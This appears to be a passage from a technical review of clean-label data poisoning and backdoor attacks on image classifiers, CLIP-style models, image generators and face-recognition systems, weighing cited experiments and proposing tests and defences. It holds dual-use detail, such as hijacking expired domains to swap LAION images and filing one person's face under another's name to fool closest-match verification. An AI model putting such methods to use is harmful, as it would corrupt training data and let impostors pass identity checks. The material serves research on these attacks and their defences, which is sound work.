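This is the best evidence for the 2018 proposal, because correctly labelled, unedited pictures caused errors on other unedited pictures. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because an autumn scene can fill most of a photograph and Yang and colleagues had removed all the autumn pictures that could have taught the network not to make these errors. They also counted errors over many test images, whereas the 2018 attack requires one particular image to receive one particular label.

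### Correct labels and a visible object

A comparison test by Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, comes closer to the proposal. They added correctly labelled photographs of a person in sunglasses to that person's training images, then tested whether the network would mistake someone else in sunglasses for that person. The added photographs amounted to 5 or 10 per cent of the person's training images. They tried five pairs of people, with ten runs for each pair at each percentage.

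The method never worked for four of the pairs. For the fifth, it succeeded 35.0 and 81.5 per cent of the time, but the network already made that mistake 26.21 per cent of the time without added photographs. Dao and colleagues think this was because the person the network wrongly named wore glasses that resembled the sunglasses. When they removed training images with strong features of the trigger, the success rate fell sharply.

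Gradient matching worked much better. Its poisons contain faint calculated changes instead of sunglasses. With the larger of the two limits on those changes, it succeeded between 85.0 and 99.4 per cent of the time for the four pairs on which the visible sunglasses had failed. Similarly, the overlay in the 2018 experiment had no effect without the feature-collision search.

The image in the sunglasses test also showed another person's face, so the sunglasses had to outweigh a face the network had learned to recognise. The attacker in the 2018 proposal would instead show the network the hidden aeroplane by itself. The aeroplane would then have no competing object, but the network has already learned to classify it as an aeroplane.

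*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a general reason for such failures. With correct labels, the attacker cannot force the network to use the trigger, so methods that rely on false labels stop working. Dao and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues got around this by making the main object harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the network had to rely on the trigger. For the frog photograph, this would mean altering the frog as well as adding an aeroplane.

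### Why the results differ

A simple calculation shows how these results can all be true. Suppose a model's score for "frog" is the sum of a score from the rest of the picture and a weight *w* for the hidden object. The correct score is 1 for a frog photograph and 0 for any other. Suppose also that *k* poisons contain the object, and that *m* clean photographs contain something the model cannot tell apart from it. If the rest of those clean photographs contributes nothing to the frog score, the weight with the smallest squared error is

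$$w=\frac{k}{k+m}\,r$$

where *r* is the average amount by which the rest of the poisoned picture falls short of the correct score. When the frog is easy to recognise, *r* is small. When the label is false, *r* is close to 1.

| Case | *k* | *m* | *r* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label, nothing to contradict it | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct label, nothing to contradict it | 50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
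| Correct label, 1,300 ordinary aeroplanes | 50 | 1,300 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In a model that chooses between "frog" and "not frog", *w* would have to exceed 0.5 for the object alone to produce the wrong answer. False labels easily raise *w* above 0.5, but a correct label leaves only a slight association, even if the network can distinguish the target from every other aeroplane.

If *m* is zero, the number of poisons cancels out, so one poison gives the same weight as fifty. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, the effect also appeared abruptly, as soon as a tiny fraction of the examples contained the cue. Real networks are less extreme, partly because common training settings penalise large weights, which discourages the use of rare features.

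Random crops that miss the frog raise *r*, but they are uncommon. The calculation also leaves out large networks' ability to memorise particular images. Even so, the evidence suggests that a few dozen correctly labelled photographs with a hidden object might slightly raise the probability of the wrong label, but would rarely change the network's answer unless the photographs also contained calculated changes.

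### The missing experiment

Researchers could begin without poisoning any data. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and its photographs of tigers and toucans often include one. They could test an ordinary ImageNet network on pictures of fences with no animals behind them. If the network gave more probability to classes that often appear with fences than to similar classes that rarely do, the association would have come from correctly labeled images alone. This would show what happens with objects that often appear together, but not with one rare object.

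Testing the 2018 proposal itself would require training new networks on altered data. Every condition below except the last would use the same base photographs. The last would add only the mislabelled target.

| Training images | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Unaltered frogs | How often the network makes the error anyway |
| Frogs with a different aeroplane | The effect of adding any aeroplane |
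| Frogs with the target aeroplane | The effect of the hidden object alone |
| Frogs with faint calculated changes only | The effect of an ordinary clean-label poison |
| Frogs with the target and faint changes | Whether the object adds anything to that poison |
| The target itself, labelled "frog" | Whether the network can learn the wrong label at all |

The experimenter could choose 60 targets of varying difficulty and randomly assign each to a different wrong class. With 50 altered photographs per target, a single training run would include 3,000 altered photographs, or about 0.23 per cent of ImageNet. Repeating the run with new assignments would show whether the probability of a wrong label rises specifically when the target appears under that label in training.

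If the outcomes were independent and none of the 60 targets received its assigned label, the true success rate would probably be below about 5 per cent. The experimenter should also record the change in probability for each target, because a weak association could exist without changing any answers.

Training with and without random crops would test whether crops that isolate the object cause the effect. Varying the object's size would show how large it must be for the effect to occur, and human reviewers could judge whether an object of that size still looks ordinary in the same images. Some networks should start from random parameters and others from an existing network.

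## Image-caption datasets collected from the web

ImageNet gives each photograph one label from a fixed list. Many newer models learn instead from hundreds of millions of web pictures, each paired with a caption taken from its page. People rarely check these captions, which can leave out much of what the picture shows.

### How a caption replaces the label

The best-known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training works like contrastive learning with two crops, except that the caption replaces the second crop. One term of the loss compares each picture with all the captions in the batch, and the other compares each caption with all the pictures.

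A user can classify a new picture by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picking the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so its loss pushes a frog picture away from "aeroplane" only when another caption in the batch mentions an aeroplane. Training on captions therefore penalises the network less for recognising a visible aeroplane than training on ImageNet's labels does.

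### What captions leave out

A caption can be accurate and still omit objects in the image. In an example from *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), the caption "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp" omits the notebook on the table. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) used findings from linguistics and cognitive science to predict what kinds of information people leave out. Public datasets did lack that information, and models trained on them did poorly on the corresponding types of reasoning. Some web captions omit even the main subject, such as one in *Squeeze Out Tokens from Sample for Finer-Grained Data Governance* (2025) that does not mention the steam locomotive in its picture.

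Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) describe this with a simple model in *CLIP Under the Microscope*. Let *z* be the content that the caption describes and *w* everything else in the picture. The picture is a function *g*(*z*, *w*), and the caption is a function *h*(*z*) of *z* only. In the ideal solution, both encoders return *z*. An unmentioned aeroplane belongs to *w*, so an ideal encoder would give the frog picture the same vector with or without the aeroplane.

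In a poisoned dataset, however, the target would appear only with captions about frogs, so it would give the network a little information about the caption. But the frog already gives the same information, as it does with correct ImageNet labels.

### Who controls the pictures

LAION-400M contains about 408 million captions, each paired with the web address of a picture, but not the pictures themselves. Anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the original websites, which may have new owners. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that 0.71 per cent of the pictures, or about 2.9 million, were on domains whose registration had expired. An outsider could have gained control of at least 0.05 per cent of the pictures, or about 200,000, for 1,000 US dollars. In three older face datasets, between 3.7 and 6.5 per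 cent of the pictures were on expired domains.

Such an outsider could change the pictures but not the captions, much like the attacker in the 2018 proposal, who does not control the labels. The outsider would also not have to wait for someone to collect a new picture, because the dataset already lists the address. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tampered with LAION-400M in this way.

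One recommended defense is to include in the dataset a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each picture, so that downloaders can reject altered ones. But this check also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved again. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures no longer closely matched the originals, and checking hashes would shrink a smaller dataset, CC-3M, to a third of its size.

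To measure what an outsider could achieve, Carlini and colleagues altered a private copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet labels, including "apple", and for each one found 1,000 replaceable pictures whose captions contained the word. They replaced each set of 1,000 with copies of a single unrelated image and trained a CLIP model for 32 passes through the data. The attack worked for six of the ten images. With only ten targets and one training run, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

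One thousand pictures out of 400 million is 0.00025 per cent. The paper's main text gives this figure, but the appendix gives 0.000025 per cent, which is ten times too small. The ten labels together required replacing 10,000 pictures, or 0.0025 per cent. The share is tiny, but each target image appeared about 32,000 times during training.

In this experiment, the target filled the whole picture, and the caption mentioned an apple that was not there. The poison was therefore equivalent to an aeroplane photograph labelled "frog", and the experiment did not test hidden objects. A test of the 2018 proposal would have kept the original pictures of apples and added a small target to each.

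### How CLIP represents several objects

The effect of a small target would depend partly on how much it contributes to the single vector that CLIP compares with the caption. Abbasi and colleagues studied this with computer-generated scenes of everyday objects, in which they could control each object's size. For each scene with one large object and three small ones, they searched for the single-object picture whose vector was closest to the scene's. Across seven models, that picture showed the large object 60 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four objects had equal influence. With photographs from COCO, it showed the large object 37 to 44 per cent of the time.

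The text encoder favours whichever object the caption names first. In captions naming four objects, the first one dominated 44 to 71 per cent of the time. This bias may be related to the bias towards large objects, because Abbasi and colleagues found that the largest object usually came early in the caption in 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION.

An object's position also affects how models label an image. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. Each model chose one of four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something else. All 17 chose "both" less often when the object was away from the centre.

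| Model | Correct, object near the centre | Correct, object off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and ViT-B/32 is the network design that Carlini and colleagues trained. Because objects in the photographs also varied in size, Chew and colleagues repeated the test with artificial pictures in which only the position changed, and they still found the gap.

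A network that gives a wrong answer in this test may still have detected the object. Chew and colleagues found that the parts of the network that process individual patches still responded to off-centre objects, and that most of the loss occurred when the network combined the patches into one vector. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024), simple classifiers trained on a network's internal representation detected the main object with an average accuracy of 100 per cent when the model's own caption mentioned it and 87 per cent when it did not. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that similar classifiers identified objects' attributes with about 90 per cent accuracy in scenes with two objects and 60 per cent in crowded ones.

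A small aeroplane in the corner of a frog picture would therefore probably affect the vector, but much less than the frog would. Training adjusts the network through that vector, so most of the adjustment would concern the frog. The target photograph, by contrast, shows the aeroplane large and near the centre, where CLIP recognises it best. Both facts make a false association less likely, but these experiments tested models that were already trained, and none of them hid a target in the training data.

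Attacks with true captions can work when the attacker adds calculated changes to the pictures. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor attack that alters pictures but not their captions, and report success rates above 80 per cent against models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. They changed only the most important regions of each picture because noise in the background was easier to see, whereas the attacker in the 2018 proposal hides the target in the background.

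### Logos in the training data of image generators

The closest parallel to the 2018 proposal in newer work involves image-generating models. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into training images where a logo would look natural, such as on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. They then fine-tuned SDXL, a public text-to-image model, on these images and prompted it for pictures without mentioning a logo.

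| Training images with the logo | Logo in output, general pictures | Logo in output, tarot-card style |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

The logo has a much stronger effect here than an unmentioned object should have on CLIP, because the two kinds of model learn from different losses. SDXL is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. In slightly simplified form, its loss is

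$$\big\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,y)\,\big\|^2$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the training picture after the software has added noise *ε*, *t* is the amount of noise, *y* is the caption and *ε<sub>θ</sub>* is the network's estimate of the noise. The loss covers the whole picture, including the logo. CLIP can ignore whatever the caption omits, but a generator has to reproduce it. If the same unmentioned logo keeps appearing, the generator learns it as something that pictures normally contain.

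Both attacks hide content in plausible places and keep the text correct, but their aims differ. The 2018 attack must make a model label an aeroplane as something else, while putting a logo in the output requires no false association with any word. Jang and colleagues also poisoned at least a quarter of the data in their main experiments, whereas the 2018 proposal would alter a few dozen pictures.

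In one variation, Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, and the generator did learn to associate it with a word. It added the logo when it received the word "backpack", even though the logo wasn't mentioned. The logo appeared in 48.5 per cent of outputs when 5 per cent of the images were poisoned, and in 8.5 per cent when 1 per cent were. A hidden-object attack requires a model to learn the reverse, producing the word when the object is in an image, and a classifier's loss encourages that much less.

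### Filtering by similarity

Builders of web datasets often use CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that match poorly. LAION-400M's builders did this, but someone who replaced a picture later would have bypassed the check. Running the filter again after download would probably remove many of the false pairs that Carlini and colleagues created, since an unrelated image should be a poor match for a caption about apples.

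A picture of a frog with a small aeroplane would probably pass the filter, which mainly measures whether the picture supports the caption. An extra object does not contradict "a frog on a leaf". CLIP's preference for large, central objects weakens the attack, but it also makes the aeroplane less likely to lower the score. In the logo experiment, the similarity between picture and caption changed by only about 0.008 on average, and Jang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could easily get past such a filter.

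More detailed checks built on CLIP have similar limits. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) looks for individual caption words that do not match the picture, but it is less accurate for small objects and backgrounds. Jang and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4o about several poisoned images at once, because the repeated logo then stood out. They left a cheaper version of this check for future work.

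### Captions written by machines

Many developers now replace or extend web captions with text generated by an image-captioning model. If the new caption reads "a frog on a leaf, with an aeroplane in the sky", it gives the network the correct word for the aeroplane. The caption still contains "frog", but the network no longer has to link that word to the aeroplane.

The hidden object's ordinary appearance gives the attack little protection against recaptioning, because a captioning model can mention an aeroplane without flagging it as suspicious. New captions would also largely defeat the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, since an accurate description of the unrelated image would not mention an apple. If a caption mentioned the logo, an image generator trained on it would probably be less likely to produce the logo when the prompt did not ask for it.

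Whether a generated caption mentions the target object depends heavily on the captioning model's instructions. The prompt for *SeFi-Image* (2026), a text-to-image model, instructs the captioning model to describe all visible content exhaustively and not to trust accompanying information that the picture contradicts. *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (2025) uses a prompt that tells its captioning model to cover all the objects in two or three sentences, but to describe only the foreground and leave out backgrounds "such as the sky or the weather". Under those instructions, the model might well omit a distant aeroplane. Captioning models also make mistakes whatever the prompt, and *CCCaption* (2026) gives examples of captions that miss visible objects or invent others.

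Even a complete caption may have a limited effect if it mentions the aeroplane near the end. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that CLIP models fine-tuned on long captions still rely heavily on the opening sentence. Swapping the first and fourth sentences made the models 9.7 per cent worse at finding the matching picture, and removing the opening summary made them 17.1 per cent worse. The researchers remedy this by dropping the opening sentence during training and using a random selection of the others, which would give an aeroplane in the fourth sentence more influence.

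## Faces in group photos

A face-recognition system normally finds every face in a group photo, cuts each one out and processes it separately. In the 2018 example, where Bob appears in photographs filed under Alice's name, the result depends on what the dataset's builders do with his cropped face.

### From a photograph to a match

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) studies backdoors in whole face-recognition systems and describes a typical system. A detector network draws a box around each face and marks points such as the eyes. An alignment program turns and scales the face so that the eyes always fall in the same places within a small square picture. An antispoofing network tries to reject printed photographs and replayed videos. An extractor network turns the square picture into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. Finally, a matcher compares the embedding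 with those of people who have enrolled (registered their faces).

The comparison usually uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A phone compares a face only with its owner's, which is called verification. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues, 2022) describes identification, which searches for a face among many enrolled people, as the more demanding task.

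Developers train the extractor on a large set of named faces, which usually doesn't include the people who later use the system. The names are used only to mark which pictures should get similar embeddings. Le Roux and colleagues criticise earlier backdoor studies for testing classifiers with one output per known person, which they say does not reflect modern systems. The 2018 example, in which a model labels a picture of Bob as "Alice", fits that older design. In a modern system, a mislabelled picture of Bob can matter in the extractor's training data or among the images stored under Alice's name.

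### Why the label stops being correct

Suppose a photograph filed under "Alice" shows Alice and Bob. The detector splits it into two pictures with one person in each, so neither is a multi-object image. The builders can then file Bob's picture under "Bob", discard it or file it under "Alice". If they file it under "Bob", it is a correct training example of him and works against the attack. If they discard it, it has no effect.

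If a picture cropped from the group photo shows only Bob, filing it under Alice creates a label error, even though "Alice" was a correct label for the whole photo. Researchers call such errors identity noise. The attack is then no longer clean-label, and anyone who compares the crop with Alice's other pictures can see the mistake.

Cropping out each face also removes the main obstacle to the aeroplane version of the attack, because nothing of Alice remains in Bob's picture for the network to use instead. A face detector isolates Bob almost every time it finds him, whereas random cropping isolates the aeroplane only occasionally.

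Occasionally, two faces are so close together that both remain in the cropped picture. Dias and colleagues found a prominent second face in 0.24 per cent of the pictures in MS1MV3, a cleaned version of the MS-Celeb-1M dataset. These 12,326 pictures belong to 8.3 per cent of the people in the dataset, usually with one picture each. Removing them, along with badly cropped pictures and images of drawings or statues, lowered average accuracy only from 97.20 to 97.19 per cent.

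### How web datasets attached names to faces

Whether Bob's face ends up under Alice's name depends on how the dataset's builders assigned names. According to *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the builders of the best-known datasets most often searched the web for a celebrity's name and filed the resulting faces under it. The builders of MS-Celeb-1M collected about 100 images for each of 100,000 celebrities this way. They deliberately left the errors in, partly because cleaning ten million images would have taken enormous effort and partly to encourage training methods that tolerate them.

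VGG-Face's builders downloaded more than 2,000 images per celebrity and assumed that the top 50 search results were correct. They trained a simple classifier on those results and used it to choose the best 1,000 images. Annotators then approved the chosen images in blocks instead of one by one.

CASIA-WebFace drew on the film website IMDb, whose photographs have name tags. Its builders started with each person's main photograph and photographs containing only one face, then added other faces if both the features and the name tags matched. Bob's face from a group photo would have been filed under Alice only if it resembled the pictures already there, which makes this a much better method for group photos than relying on a search result.

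MegaFace's builders took photographs from Flickr users' albums, grouped similar faces and treated each group as one person, without attaching names. Wang and colleagues found that some groups contained faces of several people.

Wang and colleagues had to deal with group photos in their own dataset, IMDb-Face, because many IMDb photographs show several celebrities. They compared three ways of checking faces in a trial with 30 celebrities. In the most accurate, volunteers saw three confirmed pictures of a person and drew a box around that person's face in a new photograph. They found more than 90 per cent of the right faces, with a false-positive rate below 10 per cent. Answering yes or no to one face at a time was the least reliable method, but volunteers could answer more than 1,000 such questions an hour, whereas they could draw only 180 to 300 boxes. Fifty annotators spent a month drawing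 boxes, and 1.7 million of the 2 million images remained.

### How many faces have the wrong name

Wang and colleagues estimate that face datasets with more than a million images typically have over 30 per cent identity noise. They cleaned a sample of 3.7 million images from MS-Celeb-1M and kept 1.76 million, discarding 52 per cent. From a MegaFace sample of 2.7 million, they kept 1.5 million, discarding 44 per cent. Some of the discarded images may have shown the right person, because annotators could also mark a face as doubtful. For IMDb-Face, Wang and colleagues report noise of under 2 per cent in one part of the paper and under 10 per cent in another.

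Cleaning raised accuracy even though it left less data. Wang and colleagues trained the same network on each set and tested how often it picked out the right person from a gallery of more than a million images. The figures below are for A-Softmax, a training loss designed to keep different people's embeddings well apart.

| Training data | Images | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, all | 8.6 million | 73.99% |
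| MS-Celeb-1M, sample | 3.7 million | 70.56% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned sample | 1.76 million | 73.53% |
| MegaFace, all | 4.7 million | 66.95% |
| MegaFace, sample | 2.7 million | 63.12% |
| MegaFace, cleaned sample | 1.5 million | 68.88% |

They also deliberately added errors to IMDb-Face, at rates of 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Accuracy fell more when the wrong faces belonged to other people in the dataset than when they belonged to outsiders. The A-Softmax loss did best on clean data but fell behind two simpler losses when errors were common. Adding false labels to a fixed number of correct ones also reduced accuracy, so the harm did not come only from losing good examples.

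There is less direct evidence about faces filed under the wrong person in newer datasets. Dias and colleagues searched MS1MV3 for the reverse error, one person filed under several names. They found 1,887 such people, spread across 3,850 of the 93,431 folders, or about 4 per cent. Merging the folders raised accuracy only from 97.20 to 97.23 per cent, but the network needed 21.8 per cent fewer training steps to match its earlier best result. They did not count faces filed under the wrong person.

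*WebFace42M* is a larger dataset, which its builders made by repeatedly cleaning the even larger WebFace260M with recognition networks. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) calls it the largest public web-collected dataset of its kind, as far as its authors know. The paper's experiments assign random false names to between 2 and 40 per cent of the images in a 12-million-image subset. They treat the original names as noise level zero, so they do not measure the errors already in those names.

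Random errors are also a poor model of pictures of Bob labelled as Alice. Ten such pictures in a dataset the size of MS1MV3 would be about 0.0002 per cent of the images, far too few to affect average accuracy, but all ten would push the model in the same direction. Something similar could happen without an attacker if Alice often appears in photographs with the same colleague, because a search for her name may then return that colleague. An auditor who finds ten pictures of Bob under Alice's name therefore has a good reason to remove them, but little evidence of poisoning.

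### Ten pictures of Bob among Alice's hundred

The effect of these pictures on a finished system can be calculated. Suppose the extractor is already trained, and every picture of Alice has the same embedding *a* and every picture of Bob the same embedding *b*. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.10. If a fraction *q* of the pictures stored under Alice show Bob, their average is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*, and its similarity to Bob is

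$$\frac{0.10\,(1-q)+q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2+q^2+0.20\,q(1-q)}}$$

With ten pictures of Bob among 100, *q* is 0.1. The numerator is 0.19 and the denominator is about 0.915, so Bob's similarity to the average is 0.21. Alice's is still 0.99.

| Pictures of Bob among 100 | Bob's similarity to the average | Alice's similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
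| 20 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Whether 0.21 is enough for a match depends on the threshold. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.3386 for the ViT-L network, at which the system wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of different people. At that threshold, the system would reject Bob even if Alice's folder contained ten or twenty of his pictures. Other networks and stricter settings have different thresholds, so the comparison is only a guide.

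A system that compares a new face with every stored image and uses the closest match would accept Bob if even one stored image showed him, however many showed Alice. In this simplified example, the similarity is exactly 1 because one of the stored embeddings is his own. In practice, a new photograph of him would score lower, but as high as any other two pictures of the same person.

The results differ because a few wrong pictures have little effect on an average, but a search for the closest image can match one of them however many correct pictures there are. When Dias and colleagues searched for people with several folders, they computed the average of each folder, dropped the 20 per cent of pictures least similar to it and averaged the rest. In the example, this would remove the effect entirely by dropping all ten pictures of Bob and returning his similarity to 0.10.

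In identification, if Bob has also enrolled under his own name, the closest stored image may well be in his own folder, and the system will then name him correctly. In verification, the system compares him only with Alice's images, so having his own folder does not prevent it from accepting him as Alice.

### Stored images that update themselves

Experiments on self-updating systems support the point about design. Some systems add a new picture to a user's stored images after a successful login, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a beard. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic tested whether an impostor wearing specially coloured glasses could get such a system to store misleading pictures and later accept the impostor without the glasses. Using three extractors, they simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of people and counted it as successful if the system then accepted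 more than half of the impostor's ordinary pictures.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Lovisotto and colleagues set the systems' thresholds using ten pictures per user. If the stored set also began with ten, one added picture made up about 9 per cent of it, close to Bob's share of Alice's folder. When the system gave recent pictures more weight, one added picture was enough in 86 to 98 per cent of cases with the closest-image method.

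Bob's ordinary face could not enter such a system by itself, because the system stores only pictures that it already accepts as Alice. The experiment also used fairly lenient thresholds, at which the system wrongly accepted strangers and wrongly rejected users at equal rates of between 0.9 and 3.0 per cent. A system that allows one false match in a million would probably be harder to mislead. The success rate exceeded 70 per cent within ten attempts for an attacker who knew the extractor, but was only around 15 per cent for one who had to use a substitute.

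### When Bob's pictures train the extractor

The calculation for Alice's folder assumed a fixed extractor. If the ten pictures are in its training data, they could also bring Bob's and Alice's embeddings closer together. A common training loss for faces is ArcFace, which Dias and colleagues used:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Training keeps one vector for each named person, and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the angle between a picture's embedding and the vector for person *j*. The label is *y*, *s* is a scale of 64, and *m* is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the angle to the correct person's vector count as larger than it is, so the network has to bring the picture's embedding closer to that vector.

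If a picture of Bob is labeled "Alice" and has a similarity of 0.10 to her vector, the angle between them is 84 degrees, which the margin increases to 113 degrees. The network then gives "Alice" a probability near zero, so the learning signal is close to its maximum. A correctly labeled picture of Alice with a similarity of 0.8 produces almost no signal. This may help explain why a loss with a margin performs worse when a dataset has many wrong labels.

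The attack's effect depends largely on whether Bob has a folder of his own. If he has 100 correctly filed pictures and ten under Alice, about 9 per cent of his pictures have the wrong label, and the rest train the network to tell the two apart. If he appears only under Alice, the training data has no correctly labelled pictures of him to offset the error. Outsiders reduce average accuracy less than people who are already in the dataset, but for this pair the attack would probably work better if Bob were an outsider.

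Some training methods can tolerate such errors. Sub-center ArcFace, which Dias and colleagues list among the methods for noisy labels, gives each person several vectors instead of one. Bob's ten pictures could then cluster around their own vector within Alice's class, and training would do less to pull the embeddings of the two faces together.

### Objects on the face and beside it

Most poisoning studies on faces involve backdoors, but they still provide evidence about which parts of a picture influence a face network. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects as triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They labeled the photographs containing a trigger with a false name, and these photographs made up a quarter of the training data.

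Wenger and colleagues tested three networks. With one of them, VGG16, six of the objects worked as triggers in 98 to 100 per cent of test pictures, but earrings worked in only 69 per cent. The researchers moved the triggers on and off the face to find out why.

| Trigger | Success on the face | Success off the face |
|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% |

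The trigger's content therefore mattered less than its position. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer also showed that the network relied mainly on the middle of the face. Any part of Bob's face left at the edge of Alice's picture is in the area the network uses least. Success rates of 69 to 81 per cent are still high, but the attacks used false names and poisoned a very large share of the data.

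Zelenkova and colleagues tested a defence against Saha and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, which hides its trigger in ordinary-looking training pictures through faint changes. The defence adds noise to suspicious pictures before training. It reduced the attack's success rate to at most 20 per cent and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 per cent.

### Backdoors in the whole system

A false match in the extractor does not help an attacker whose face never reaches it. Le Roux and colleagues therefore tested 15 attack scenarios on 20 complete systems. In their main scenario, an insider enrols while wearing a trigger, and other people later wear the same trigger to match the insider. They measure success by multiplying the rates at which triggered faces pass each stage:

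$$\text{survival rate}=P_{\text{detected}}\times P_{\text{accepted as live}}\times P_{\text{matched}}$$

In one system, a small patch fooled the poisoned extractor 97.8 per cent of the time. The detector found 99.0 per cent of the faces with the patch, but the antispoofing network let through only 20.5 per cent, so the survival rate was 19.8 per cent. A faint wave pattern across the face had a survival rate of 71.3 per cent. Poisoning only the detector gave a survival rate of up to 93.4 per cent, because badly aligned faces caused errors in the later stages.

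Bob wears no trigger, so the detector and the antispoofing network should treat him like anyone else. Matching Alice is harder because she enrolled normally, whereas the main scenario works because both faces carry the same pattern. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make a triggered face match people who had enrolled without the pattern, which is closer to Bob's case. This succeeded at most 15.2 per cent of the time when they tested the extractors alone. However, they were trying to match many different people, and matching only Alice might be easier.

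Le Roux and colleagues also reduced the number of poisons in the attack on the extractor. With false labels and a patch, the attack still worked almost perfectly when 0.05 per cent of the training images were poisoned, but at 0.01 per cent its success rate was between 0.4 and 4.2 per cent. They think the network forgot the trigger between the rare batches that contained it. In a dataset the size of MS1MV3, 0.01 per cent is about 520 images, so ten pictures of Bob are well below the level that failed. The limit may be different for a face than for a patch, because the network already responds strongly to faces.

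Their proposed defence removes the ten people the network learns to recognise fastest early in training, because a repeated trigger is easier to learn than a face. It stopped the backdoor in all five extractors. It would probably miss Alice's folder, since a mixture of two people should be harder to learn than one.

A test with real cameras used a beige sticky note as the trigger. It worked about 70 per cent of the time when both pictures were taken on the same day, but only about 20 per cent when they were taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. Bob's face should be less affected by such changes, because extractors learn to allow for them in faces but not in sticky notes.

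### Poisoning one's own photographs

Some people have used data poisoning to protect themselves from face recognition. Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey, a similar web service, make faint changes to a person's photographs before the person posts them. If a company collects the altered photographs, its system should fail to recognise the person in new, unaltered ones. Like the 2018 proposal, this method keeps the labels correct and needs no trigger.

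In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities, with one person at a time using the protection. The system matched each new picture to the closest stored image. The tools raised the error rate for the protected person from 8 per cent to between 55 and 77 per cent when the system used an ordinary extractor. The researchers then altered other people's photographs with the same tools and retrained the extractor on both the originals and the altered copies. After that, the system recognised protected people as accurately as it recognised everyone else.

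A company can defeat the tools without knowing about them. The updated version of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused errors 100 per cent of the time with the extractor it was designed for but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had trained further on faces. They argue that people who post photographs are always at a disadvantage, because they cannot change a photograph once someone has collected it, while the collector can wait for a better extractor and apply it to the old pictures.

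Leaving a single photograph unaltered also greatly weakened the protection. The system compares each new face with the closest stored image, so one clear picture under the right name is enough to recognise someone. This is also why, in the example with Alice and Bob, one clear picture of Bob under Alice's name makes the system confuse him with her.

A face filed under the wrong name keeps its effect as extractors improve, unlike faint changes to an image. A better extractor would more reliably match new photos of Bob to the picture of him stored under Alice's name, so a system that uses the closest image would be more likely to identify him as Alice until someone corrected the name.

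## What a human reviewer would notice

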